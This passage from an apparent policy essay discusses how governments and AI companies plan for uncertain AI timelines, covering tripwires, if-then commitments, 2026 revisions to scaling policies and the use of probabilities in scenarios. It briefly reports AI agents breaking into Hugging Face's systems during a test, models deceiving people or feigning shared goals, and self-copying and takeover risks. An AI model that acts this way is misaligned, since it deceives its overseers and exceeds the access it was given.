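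Sarma and colleagues concede that the argument can justify almost any expense. If someone claims that preparation would prevent a catastrophe and puts the gain at 6,000 points instead of 45, the probability required by the formula falls to 0.25 per cent. One safeguard is to ask whether the measure would prevent the harm. If building capacity takes 6 years, for instance, it gains only 10 points over waiting in the 5-year scenario, and the required probability rises to 60 per cent.

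Sarma and colleagues respond to the dispute by looking for measures that are useful in every scenario, which are those with a small *L* in the formula. This approach seems right for testing and expertise, but it leaves open what to do about dangers that only expensive measures could reduce.

### Signposts

A ministry that builds capacity needs signposts that appear early enough to act on. If it needs 18 months to expand the payment system and mass layoffs begin 12 months after a signpost appears, people will go without help for 6 months. Earlier signposts give more time but are usually less reliable, so a ministry that acts on them will sometimes expand the system unnecessarily.

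Some of the most useful signposts are hard for outsiders to see. Only AI companies can properly measure the share of AI research that AI does, for example, and a company may be reluctant to publish its figure if others don't, because doing so could attract regulators or help competitors. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies agree on common measurements, perhaps with government help. They also warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI came in the late 2020s.

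They list five areas to watch, linked to the main disputes about AI, and describe the state of each in early 2026. Several descriptions are already out of date:

| Area | Early 2026 | Later in 2026 | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | Well below experts on tests such as FrontierMath | GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest problems | Whether current methods suffice |
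| Automation of AI research | AI speeds up programming and research, but people direct the strategy | Anthropic says its model leads 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision | The speed of takeoff |
| Economic use | Some workers are more productive, with no visible effect on national statistics | 22% of American firms use AI, up from 18% eight months earlier | The speed of diffusion |
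| Computing power | The largest training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | The best score on Epoch AI's index is still rising by about 14 points a year | Whether more computing power keeps producing better models |
| Sensitive capabilities | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | OpenAI gives two models its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity | Security |

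QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports the FrontierMath result for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. For governments, the most important change is probably OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model meets the Critical threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's statement that the model had helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. These are the company's own claims, but "limited ability" no longer fits what they describe.

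### Doubts about automatic tripwires

A *tripwire* is a signpost with a response decided in advance. Sarma and colleagues are wary of using their indicators as tripwires. AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were meant to stay hard for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any single result. They give three reasons: a threshold is difficult to specify beforehand, people dispute its significance once a system crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody could foresee.

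FrontierMath, a mathematics test, supports their case. A labour ministry that had chosen it as a tripwire would have had to expand retraining in the autumn of 2026, although its results are a poor guide to how many office workers will lose their jobs.

The same report nevertheless recommends concrete triggers for *reassessing* a plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials should revise their longer-timeline scenarios if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. This is consistent with their doubts, because officials commit only to reconsidering the plan, not to a particular response. But officials can easily keep that commitment without changing anything. A government with reason to fear that it will ignore bad news or give in to lobbying may want to make a stricter commitment.

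### If-then commitments

Since late 2023, AI companies have published rules that tie precautions to what their models can do rather than to a date. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay deployment or development if the safeguards aren't ready.

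In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise someone without relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps above 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. A developer whose model can do this may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent determined users from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model so that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If it cannot do both, it should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

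People who disagree about timing can accept the same commitment because they only need to agree on which safeguards the capability would require. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will take decades, or never come, will expect the commitment to require little beyond the tests.

Finding out whether a model has crossed the tripwire is harder. Nobody can ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so developers mostly set models easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is unlikely to manage the whole process. But it might do better with different instructions or more tools, and a model that passes may have memorised the answers. Karnofsky recommends acting when tests suggest a model is getting close, and accepts that developers can probably never rule out a dangerous capability completely.

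He also thinks such commitments are poorly suited to harm that builds up through many small incidents. Gradual job losses seem to be an example, so the labour ministry could not rely on this method alone. In a follow-up that December, Karnofsky (2024) sketched possible tripwires for AI more broadly.

### What happened to the tripwires in 2026

Karnofsky warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run. Anthropic's experience partly supports his warning. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive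 saw no sense in binding the company alone while its competitors continued.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Roughly, this means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has helped double the pace of AI progress.

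- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

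Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

In 2024, Karnofsky suggested that companies could include an "escape clause" allowing them to abandon a commitment if a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. Under such a clause, a company has to pause unless it can point to such a rival. The new policy goes further by requiring a pause only if the company has good evidence about its competitors. If it doesn't know what they are doing, which will often be the case, it doesn't have to pause.

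Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful will set the pace. That could well be true, but every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will stop. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it has broken its commitments.

Anthropic also had trouble defining its threshold for automated AI research. Two weeks before the February rewrite, it said that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the existing threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. The rewritten threshold referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. In April the company clarified that it meant faster progress in AI, not more productive researchers. In July it added that steady progress would not count,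 even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Each change is defensible, but together they show how hard it is to define a threshold in advance.

OpenAI's tripwire did have consequences. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for greater caution: early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring used about 20 per cent more computing power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described pausing internal training and holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when the company needed more time to meet its safety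 standards.

It is hard to tell whether this caution came more from the tripwire or the break-in. The consequences were also milder than the 2024 rules might have suggested. Under the version Karnofsky described, OpenAI could not continue developing a model that still rated "critical" after safeguards. In 2026 it rated two models Critical and released both with stronger safeguards, though GPT-6 Cyber went only to vetted customers. OpenAI was rewriting its rules as Astra approached the threshold.

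In its most recent delay, which did not involve a tripwire, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by about six weeks to improve security and safety. The company said that no incident had prompted the decision (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using newly trained models for AI research. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is weak evidence that investors will tolerate a short delay.

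The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what tripwires people might have written in 2020, and suggests that one would have been AI that deceives people or pretends to share its developers' goals. It argues that companies should pause because models have now done or nearly done everything on such a list. This is a reasonable warning about how easily people get used to such behavior, but anyone can choose the right tripwires in hindsight. Some early ones were also badly placed. In 2024 Anthropic decided that its original threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate independently was too low to require stronger protections, and replaced it with a checkpoint for further testing.

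When a company moves a threshold, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or is avoiding an inconvenient promise. They have more reason to trust the change if the company makes it while its models are still far below the threshold. Neither Anthropic's rewrite in February nor OpenAI's in August was made that early.

Laws could solve the problem Anthropic describes, because they would bind its competitors too. GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable" but wants legislation that includes independent testing and limits on how far AI can improve itself. Under his proposal, regulators could block the training of models whose risks they considered unacceptable.

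The labour ministry's choice depends partly on whether companies will pause, because a long enough pause would give it time to finish its system. Suppose preparation takes 6 years, but a long enough pause would raise the score of building capacity in the 5-year scenario from 15 back to 50. If the officials think such a pause is as likely as not, the average score is 32.5. Building capacity then has the highest expected payoff across the two extreme scenarios if *p* is between about 35 and 55 per cent. The original range was wider, at 25 to 69 per cent, but with no chance of a pause there is no such range. However, the ministry would need a pause of about a year, and Anthropic's delay was six weeks.

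## Whether scenarios can do without probabilities

Once preparation takes 6 years, the labour ministry's choice of plan depends on how likely its officials think AGI is within 5 years. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, describes a persistent controversy among scenario planners about whether to supply such probabilities.

### The case for leaving them out

Peter Schwartz, who led scenario planning at Shell in the 1980s, advised against probabilities in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) because managers are tempted to take only the most likely scenario seriously. If officials learn that one of four scenarios has a 40 per cent chance, they may plan only for that one, even though the other three together are more likely.

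Wack saw a similar danger even in scenarios without numbers. He warned in 1985 that if three scenarios differ along a single dimension, many managers will treat the middle one as the baseline. Korinek's three scenarios for AGI invite this reading because the middle one is called "baseline".

People can also read more knowledge into a number than anyone has. An insurer who puts the chance of a house fire at 0.3 per cent bases that figure on records of many houses. An official who reads that AGI has a 17 per cent chance of arriving by 2032 may assume that someone has comparable evidence, but forecasts of AGI have no track record.

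Shell's planners in the 1970s and 1980s also objected that probabilities require a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and planners who look decades ahead cannot list futures they haven't imagined. Planners can reserve 20 per cent for "something else", but they have little basis for choosing 20 rather than 5 or 50, and they can't test a plan against a future they haven't described.

Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, proposes an alternative based on the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who asked how surprised a person would be if something happened. Several rival futures can all be entirely unsurprising, so a planner can add another without making the others more surprising. Probabilities must add up to one, so a new possibility always reduces the probability of some others. Shackle's approach suits a planner who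 is still looking for scenarios, but it is less helpful for choosing between them, because two futures can be equally unsurprising even if one is much more likely.

Finally, arguments about odds can use up the time for preparation, even when the answer would not change the plan.

Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, do not accept that planners have to choose between the two. They think the field has suffered from "infertile distinctions" and hope to open up new ways of producing scenarios, though they describe their findings as tentative.

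### How planners weigh scenarios anyway

A planner who publishes three scenarios has left out many others, usually because they seemed too unlikely to matter. Korinek (2024) makes this judgement explicit in his lecture slides, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, which list the three scenarios to which he gives a probability above 10 per cent: business as usual, AGI within 20 years, and AGI within 3 to 5 years.

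Saying that each of the three scenarios has more than a 10 per cent chance is more informative than giving no number, but it leaves a wide range. If the scenarios exclude one another, none can have more than an 80 per cent chance. The chance of AGI within 3 to 5 years could then be anywhere between 10 and 80 per cent, and the labour ministry would want to wait if it were near 10 but run a crash programme if it were near 80.

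Treating all scenarios as equally likely, which some planners do to stay neutral (Millett reviews the argument), still assigns them probabilities, and these depend on how the planner divides up the future. With three scenarios, the ministry would give AGI within 5 years a one-in-three chance. If its staff then split that scenario into one version with rapid adoption and one with gradual adoption, there would be four scenarios, and the chance of AGI within 5 years would rise to one in two even though nobody had learned anything about AI.

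Spending decisions also imply judgments about how likely each scenario is. Suppose the ministry has a million left and can spend it on one of two measures. The first would save 30 million, but only if AGI arrives within 5 years. The second would save 10 million, but only under business as usual. Officials who choose the first in order to save the most on average are acting as if AGI within 5 years is at least a third as likely as business as usual. They might instead choose it because they care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average. Even then, they have presumably ruled out spending the million on preparing for an asteroid strike because they think one too unlikely, which is also a judgment of probability.

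Millett counters that scenarios can carry *Bayesian* probabilities, which express a person's degree of belief and openly include assumptions, imagination and expert judgement. These probabilities don't require a count of past AGI cases. Because they state a belief as a number, other people can question it, compare it with their own and score it later.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

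Officials need a detailed scenario to test plans against, but every added detail makes the scenario less likely. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. With ten such steps, it is about 11 per cent. A reader who finds each step believable may not notice how improbable the whole scenario is.

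A scenario's outcome may be much more likely than the specific events it describes. AI could cause mass unemployment by many routes, so an official who gives one detailed account of it an 11 per cent chance could reasonably give mass unemployment itself a 40 per cent chance.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied how people judge such combinations in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known problem, they described Linda, a 31-year-old who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second answer, which cannot be more likely than the first because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

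Another of their experiments was closer to scenario planning. At a conference on forecasting in Istanbul in July 1982, they questioned 115 professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, so the combination seemed more than three times as likely as the suspension alone, even though it required more to happen.

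Critics such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer object that people may not take "probable" in its mathematical sense. Tversky and Kahneman themselves found that people make the mistake less often when asked how many out of 100 people fit a description. Students may also have understood "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, because the other answer mentions feminism. The Istanbul result is harder to explain this way, because each analyst saw only one version.

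Readers of *AI 2027* could make the same mistake. A version of the story that leaves open why OpenBrain keeps going must be at least as probable as the one in which China steals Agent-2, because it includes the theft and every other possible reason. The version with the theft may still seem more likely, because the theft explains why OpenBrain is afraid to pause.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, describes a related problem he found in scenario exercises. He asked specialists on Canada and Japan to give probabilities for sets of possible futures, including whether Quebec would leave Canada. The futures in each set excluded one another and covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added up to one. When the specialists worked through scenarios of how the different futures could come about, their probabilities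 added up to more than one.

For example, an expert might first give three futures probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. Imagining the second in detail makes it seem more likely, so she raises it to 40, then raises the third to 25 for the same reason. The total is now 135 per cent. Dividing each probability by 1.35 would bring the total back to 100, but it would also lower the first from 70 to about 52 per cent, even though she has learned nothing that counts against that future.

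Tetlock found the effect was stronger among "foxes", who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one. Foxes were normally the better forecasters, but they could also think of ways for almost anything to happen.

His result is a good reason not to ask for probabilities immediately after a scenario workshop, but it does little to justify omitting them altogether. Participants who never write down probabilities may leave with the same exaggerated impressions, and they won't see the error that a total above 100% would reveal.

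### The dispute over the IPCC's scenarios

Climate researchers argued in 2001 about whether scenarios need probabilities, after the IPCC published its emissions scenarios and declined to say how likely any of them was. Combined with different climate models, the scenarios gave a warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100, which might be manageable at the low end and disastrous at the high end.

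The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in *What Is 'Dangerous' Climate Change?*, a commentary in *Nature*, that policymakers needed probabilities to judge how serious the danger was, and that if the experts gave none, people who knew less would supply their own. To show what could go wrong, he gave every combination of emissions scenario and climate model equal weight and calculated the chance of more than 3.5°C of warming, which was 23 per cent with one selection of models and 39 per cent with another.

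Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to write the scenarios, replied two months later in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate*. They argued that researchers in the natural sciences can establish probabilities by repeating measurements, but that the world's population, economy and technology will develop only once, and depend on one another and on what people choose. They feared that Schneider's proposal would replace honest uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

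Their point about repetition rules out only probabilities based on frequencies, which Schneider was not asking for. Their point about choice is stronger. A government deciding whether to tax carbon should not assign a probability to its own decision, such as a 40 per cent chance of adopting the tax. It can instead prepare separate forecasts for a world with the tax and a world without it, and use probabilities only for what it doesn't control, such as how quickly solar power becomes cheaper. The same applies to a government considering a pause in AI development.

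Later in 2001, while the dispute continued, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90 per cent chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C if governments adopted no climate policies. Their result depends partly on how many high- and low-emission scenarios the IPCC happened to write.

The history of RCP8.5 suggests that Schneider was right about users. Nobody gave that pathway an official probability, and many people came to treat it as the expected future. Researchers left such high emissions out of the 2026 scenarios because they considered them implausible, which is also a rough judgement of likelihood.

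### Planning from a broad distribution

A planner can also start with probabilities without reducing them to a single date. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) argues that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, with their probability spread over many years. Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, defines transformative AI as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. He chose this high threshold because most plans need to produce results before AI reaches it.

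His first argument is that too many informed people disagree. Someone confident of a narrow range of years has to believe that those who disagree are very unlikely to see things more clearly, but if they are equally well informed, they will see things more clearly about half the time. His second argument is that many of these people are very uncertain.

Even Kokotajlo, whom people associate with early dates, has a broad distribution for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the version Ord discusses, the single likeliest year is 2028, but there is only a 27 per cent chance that such AI exists by then. The median is 2030, and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides the distribution by American presidential terms:

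| Presidential term | Kokotajlo's probability of arrival |
|---|---|
| The current one | 28% |
| The next | 35% |
| The one after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

The next term is the most likely, but a government that prepared only for that one would be wrong nearly two times out of three. Showing the full distribution addresses part of Schwartz's worry, because it makes it harder to mistake the most likely period for a near certainty. Ord's own median is 2038, and his 80 per cent range is 3 to 100 years.

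Ord compares governments to a mayor whose town lies beside a volcano. If experts see a 20 per cent chance of an eruption within a year, the mayor can't ignore it just because it's also credible that there will be no eruption. In a later interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he adds that the town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon, and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption comes in ten years.

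Ord mainly advises individuals not to abandon slow projects too quickly. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and sees about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive sooner. If the book would be worth 100 units without that risk, its expected value is 0.8 × 100 = 80, so it is still a better choice than a quick project worth 60. The same reasoning can favour a doctorate, a new organisation or a long career in government.

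He also suggests relying less on current conditions, which may change before transformative AI arrives. By 2035 the leading companies, the American government and public opinion about AI could all be different. People who give up their principles to please whoever is in power now may gain little from it.

A community can spread its work across timelines in a way that one person can't. In the interview, Ord recommends that individuals specialise in what they are well placed to do, while governments and the AI safety community make sure somebody prepares for each plausible arrival period. He thinks governments do too little about early arrival, whereas people already working on AI risk may do too little about late arrival.

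Ord also warns against choosing plans to minimise regret. People picture how foolish they would feel if AI overtook a project after years of work, but a decision can be right given what they knew and still turn out badly. This is partly an objection to minimax regret, the rule the ministry used to compare its plans. Planners who trust their probabilities should accept the objection, but those who don't may see limiting regret as the best they can do.

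### Replies to Ord

One reader agreed that distributions should be broad but thought most people should still concentrate on short timelines. He gave two main reasons besides the small number of people now working on AI risk. The near future is easier to plan for because less will have changed, and he considers early arrival more dangerous. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to be more useful if AI arrives late than work aimed at long timelines would be if it arrives early.

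His probabilities were higher too. He gave about a 25 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50 per cent chance within five. If full automation made Ord's book useless, the book's expected value would be 50 instead of 80, and the quick project worth 60 would be the better choice. So the two men can both accept the argument for broad timelines and still give a young researcher opposite advice.

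Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that Forethought describes as rough, separates the probability of a scenario from the "leverage" of acting in it, meaning how much good a given effort would do if that scenario came about. Planners need both. If early arrival has a 20 per cent chance and late arrival 80, effort aimed at early arrival needs more than four times the leverage to be the better use of resources. According to the note, early arrival is more neglected and carries a higher risk of AI takeover, but people who cite these points overlook considerations on the other side.

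Another reader doubted that focusing on short timelines does little harm if they are wrong. AI companies can use the claim that powerful AI is coming soon to justify building it, which speeds up its development. Someone else argued that the AI safety community was not hedging well against the early arrival of powerful AI, because it put too little effort into delaying AI and too much into research that would take too long if timelines are short.

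Readers also questioned which event Ord's distribution covers. His essay gives three examples of a transformative threshold, which are the points when AI could take over the world, when half of all people are permanently unemployable, and when technological progress has doubled in speed. These could happen years apart, so each might need its own distribution. Ord replied that he knew of no precise definition that would serve his purpose. A forecaster who used a measurable milestone, such as the automation of 99 per cent of remote jobs, would have to estimate how it relates to the deadline that matters. That is a fair defence for someone choosing a career, but a labour ministry needs the distribution for unemployment specifically.

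Accepting a wide range of dates also leaves much of the disagreement unresolved. Two people can agree that transformative AI will probably arrive between 3 and 100 years from now, yet differ by a factor of two on the probability that it arrives in the next five years, the period that matters most to anyone deciding what to do now.

### Forecasts within scenarios

Planners can also keep their scenarios and ask forecasters for a *conditional forecast* about each one, which is an estimate of what will happen if something else happens first. METR (2025) tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot survey of 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters. In one question, participants estimated the probability that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. The labour ministry would learn from the answers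 whether people disagree, as Ruth and Ines do, about what follows from automated research.

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, wrote four scenarios set in 2030 and held a workshop to forecast answers to questions about AI risk and policy. About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered each question on average, and the organisers warned against treating the results as authoritative.

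The Forecasting Research Institute has gone further by asking for weights on the scenarios themselves. It gives forecasters three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can write a good literature review and handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
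- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days.

*Introducing LEAP* reports that in the first wave of the institute's standing panel, in 2025, the average expert gave 28 per cent to the slow scenario and 23 per cent to the rapid one. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, so people who expected less had no suitable option. It also objected that the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, then reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities.

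The share of the panel that will choose a scenario is different from the probability that the scenario will win. A forecaster who is certain that 60 per cent of the panel will choose "moderate" and 40 per cent "slow" would answer 60 and 40 if asked for the shares, despite having no doubt that "moderate" will win. The institute agreed to make clearer that the figures concern which scenario best matches reality. On that reading, "slow" also covers anything slower, so a high figure for it doesn't mean that forecasters expect all the progress it describes.

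The latest weights come from a separate survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people for the probability that each of three scenarios would be the best match in 2030. They checked that the three probabilities added up to one and let people revise answers that failed their checks, a sensible precaution given Tetlock's experiments.

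| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The averages are similar, but individuals differ a great deal. The middle half of AI experts' answers for the slow scenario ranged from 16.5 to 60 per cent. Only 69 economists remained in the final sample, and they were younger and less often cited than those the researchers had invited. Most answered before AI companies published their 2026 figures on automated research, so the weights on rapid progress may already be too low.

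The participants also forecast the American economy, overall and within each scenario. The median economist expected annual growth in the late 2040s of 2.5 per cent overall and 3.5 per cent if progress up to 2030 is rapid. In the rapid scenario, economists' typical 80 per cent range ran from 1 to 7 per cent, so a finance ministry that knew which scenario had come about would still be very uncertain about growth. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists expected that in that scenario the share of adults in the labour force would fall from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 55 per cent by 2050, and they attributed about half of the fall to AI.

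Karger and colleagues then calculated that most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress. If that is right, better forecasts of AI capability would leave most of this dispute unresolved. Overall growth forecasts alone could not have shown this, because someone who expects slow progress and someone who expects rapid progress with little economic effect might give the same figure.

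The labour ministry could combine such weights with its own estimates. Suppose it would need 100,000 retraining places after slow progress, 300,000 after moderate progress and 1.5 million after rapid progress. With the economists' weights, the average is

0.386 × 100,000 + 0.474 × 300,000 + 0.14 × 1,500,000 ≈ 391,000.

The rapid scenario contributes more than half of this average despite having only a 14 per cent chance. The ministry can use the figure to estimate the average cost of retraining, but should not simply build 391,000 places, which would be too many in two scenarios and about 1.1 million too few in the rapid one. An official who disagrees with the economists can use different probabilities without redoing the estimates for each scenario.

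Planners who distrust exact probabilities can use ranges. If the same plan is best at every probability in the range, they need no further precision. If the ministry's officials can say only that AGI within 5 years has a 10 to 40 per cent chance, the range includes the 25 per cent at which building capacity becomes better than waiting, so it is worth trying to learn whether the chance is above or below that figure. Planners should also check where a range comes from, because one that covers the middle half of a survey's answers leaves out the views of the other half of respondents.

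Weights also need regular revision. The Forecasting Research Institute found that between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters on its panel raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06.

### What planners can conclude without probabilities

Some conclusions need only the scenarios and an estimate of how each plan would do in them, while others also need at least a rough judgement of how likely the scenarios are.

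| Conclusion | Does it need probabilities? |
|---|---|
| A plan fails if AGI arrives within 5 years | No |
| One plan does at least as well as another in every scenario, and better in one | No |
| A plan meets a stated standard in every scenario in the set | No, but choosing the set involves judgements of likelihood |
| A measure is worth its cost if AGI within 5 years has more than a 25 per cent chance | No, because the threshold depends only on costs and benefits |
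| The chance is above that threshold | Yes, though a range may be enough |
| A scenario is too unlikely to plan for | Yes, at least roughly |
| One plan has better results on average than another, when each is better in some scenarios | Yes, though a range may be enough |
| A budget divided between early and late arrival does the most good on average | Yes |
| New evidence makes early arrival twice as likely as before | Yes |

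Planners can use a rule such as maximin to choose a plan without probabilities, but they cannot show that it will do better on average than the plan they rejected. A labour ministry can show the finance ministry, without probabilities, that waiting would leave people without help if AGI arrived within 5 years. But to justify spending money on preparing for that instead of on hospitals, it has to argue that AGI is likely enough to arrive that soon.

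## Whether scenario planning improves decisions

Companies adopted scenario planning long before researchers tested whether it improves decisions. By 1981, 38 per cent of the companies in the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American firms, reported using it. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) report that they searched for experiments on whether it affects managers' judgement and found only three, all with students.

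### Experiments with students

In 1993 Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast figures such as profit margins or market share and to give a range around each forecast. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. A manager whose range for market share grows from 18–22 per cent to 12–28 per cent has become less confident, which is an improvement if the first range was too narrow. But Schoemaker had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just because they thought about the question twice.

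Kuhn and Sniezek did use a control group, in 1996, and found the opposite. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast such things as world population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead, and those who had used scenarios were more confident than those who had not. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because of the control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew more about their subjects. Forecasting AGI is more like the undergraduates' task, since AGI is a distant and unfamiliar event. An AI workshop could therefore leave an official more confident than the evidence supports. Tetlock's specialists were overconfident in this way when they gave probabilities that added up to more than one.

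The third experiment concerned *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described differently. An official with this bias might approve a programme that "saves 200 of 600 jobs" but reject it if it is described as one that "loses 400 of 600". Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated their own decisions, and people who have just finished a demanding exercise may overrate its benefits.

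*Overcoming strategic persistence* used a business simulation in which players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Players who imagined several scenarios found it easier to switch because they came to believe in a new strategy. The effect depended on how well they had been doing before. *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility*, a quasi-experiment, found no significant change in participants' perceptions of their organisations' agility.

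### Workshops with transport planners

Phadnis and colleagues studied whether scenarios affect experts making real decisions. They held three workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing investments for the next 30 years. The agencies invited company executives, government planners and others who knew the region.

Participants first said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. Each then received one scenario and spent the morning discussing it in a group. They divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that scenario, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. In the afternoon the groups compared results and looked for investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none. Participants answered the original questions again after the morning session and at the end.

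The workshops had no consistent effect on confidence. At an ocean port, participants changed 70 per cent of their judgements by the end of the day, but their average confidence stayed at 81 per cent, with some becoming more confident and others less.

The morning session affected their advice more systematically. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the judgements its members changed became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent for all investments. When a group had found an investment wasteful, 69 per cent of the changed judgements became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent for all investments. Participants who had been certain at the start were about half as likely as average to change a judgement.

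Someone who has read *AI 2027* and no other scenario is in the same position as these planners at midday. That reader may come to favour measures that would help in that scenario and undervalue those that would help if AI stalled or spread slowly. This is a good reason to give officials a set of contrasting scenarios, even if one seems far more likely than the others.

In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The options ranged from committing to specific projects, which was the least flexible, to setting money aside and deciding later how to spend it, which was the most flexible.

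| Option | Before the workshop | After several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
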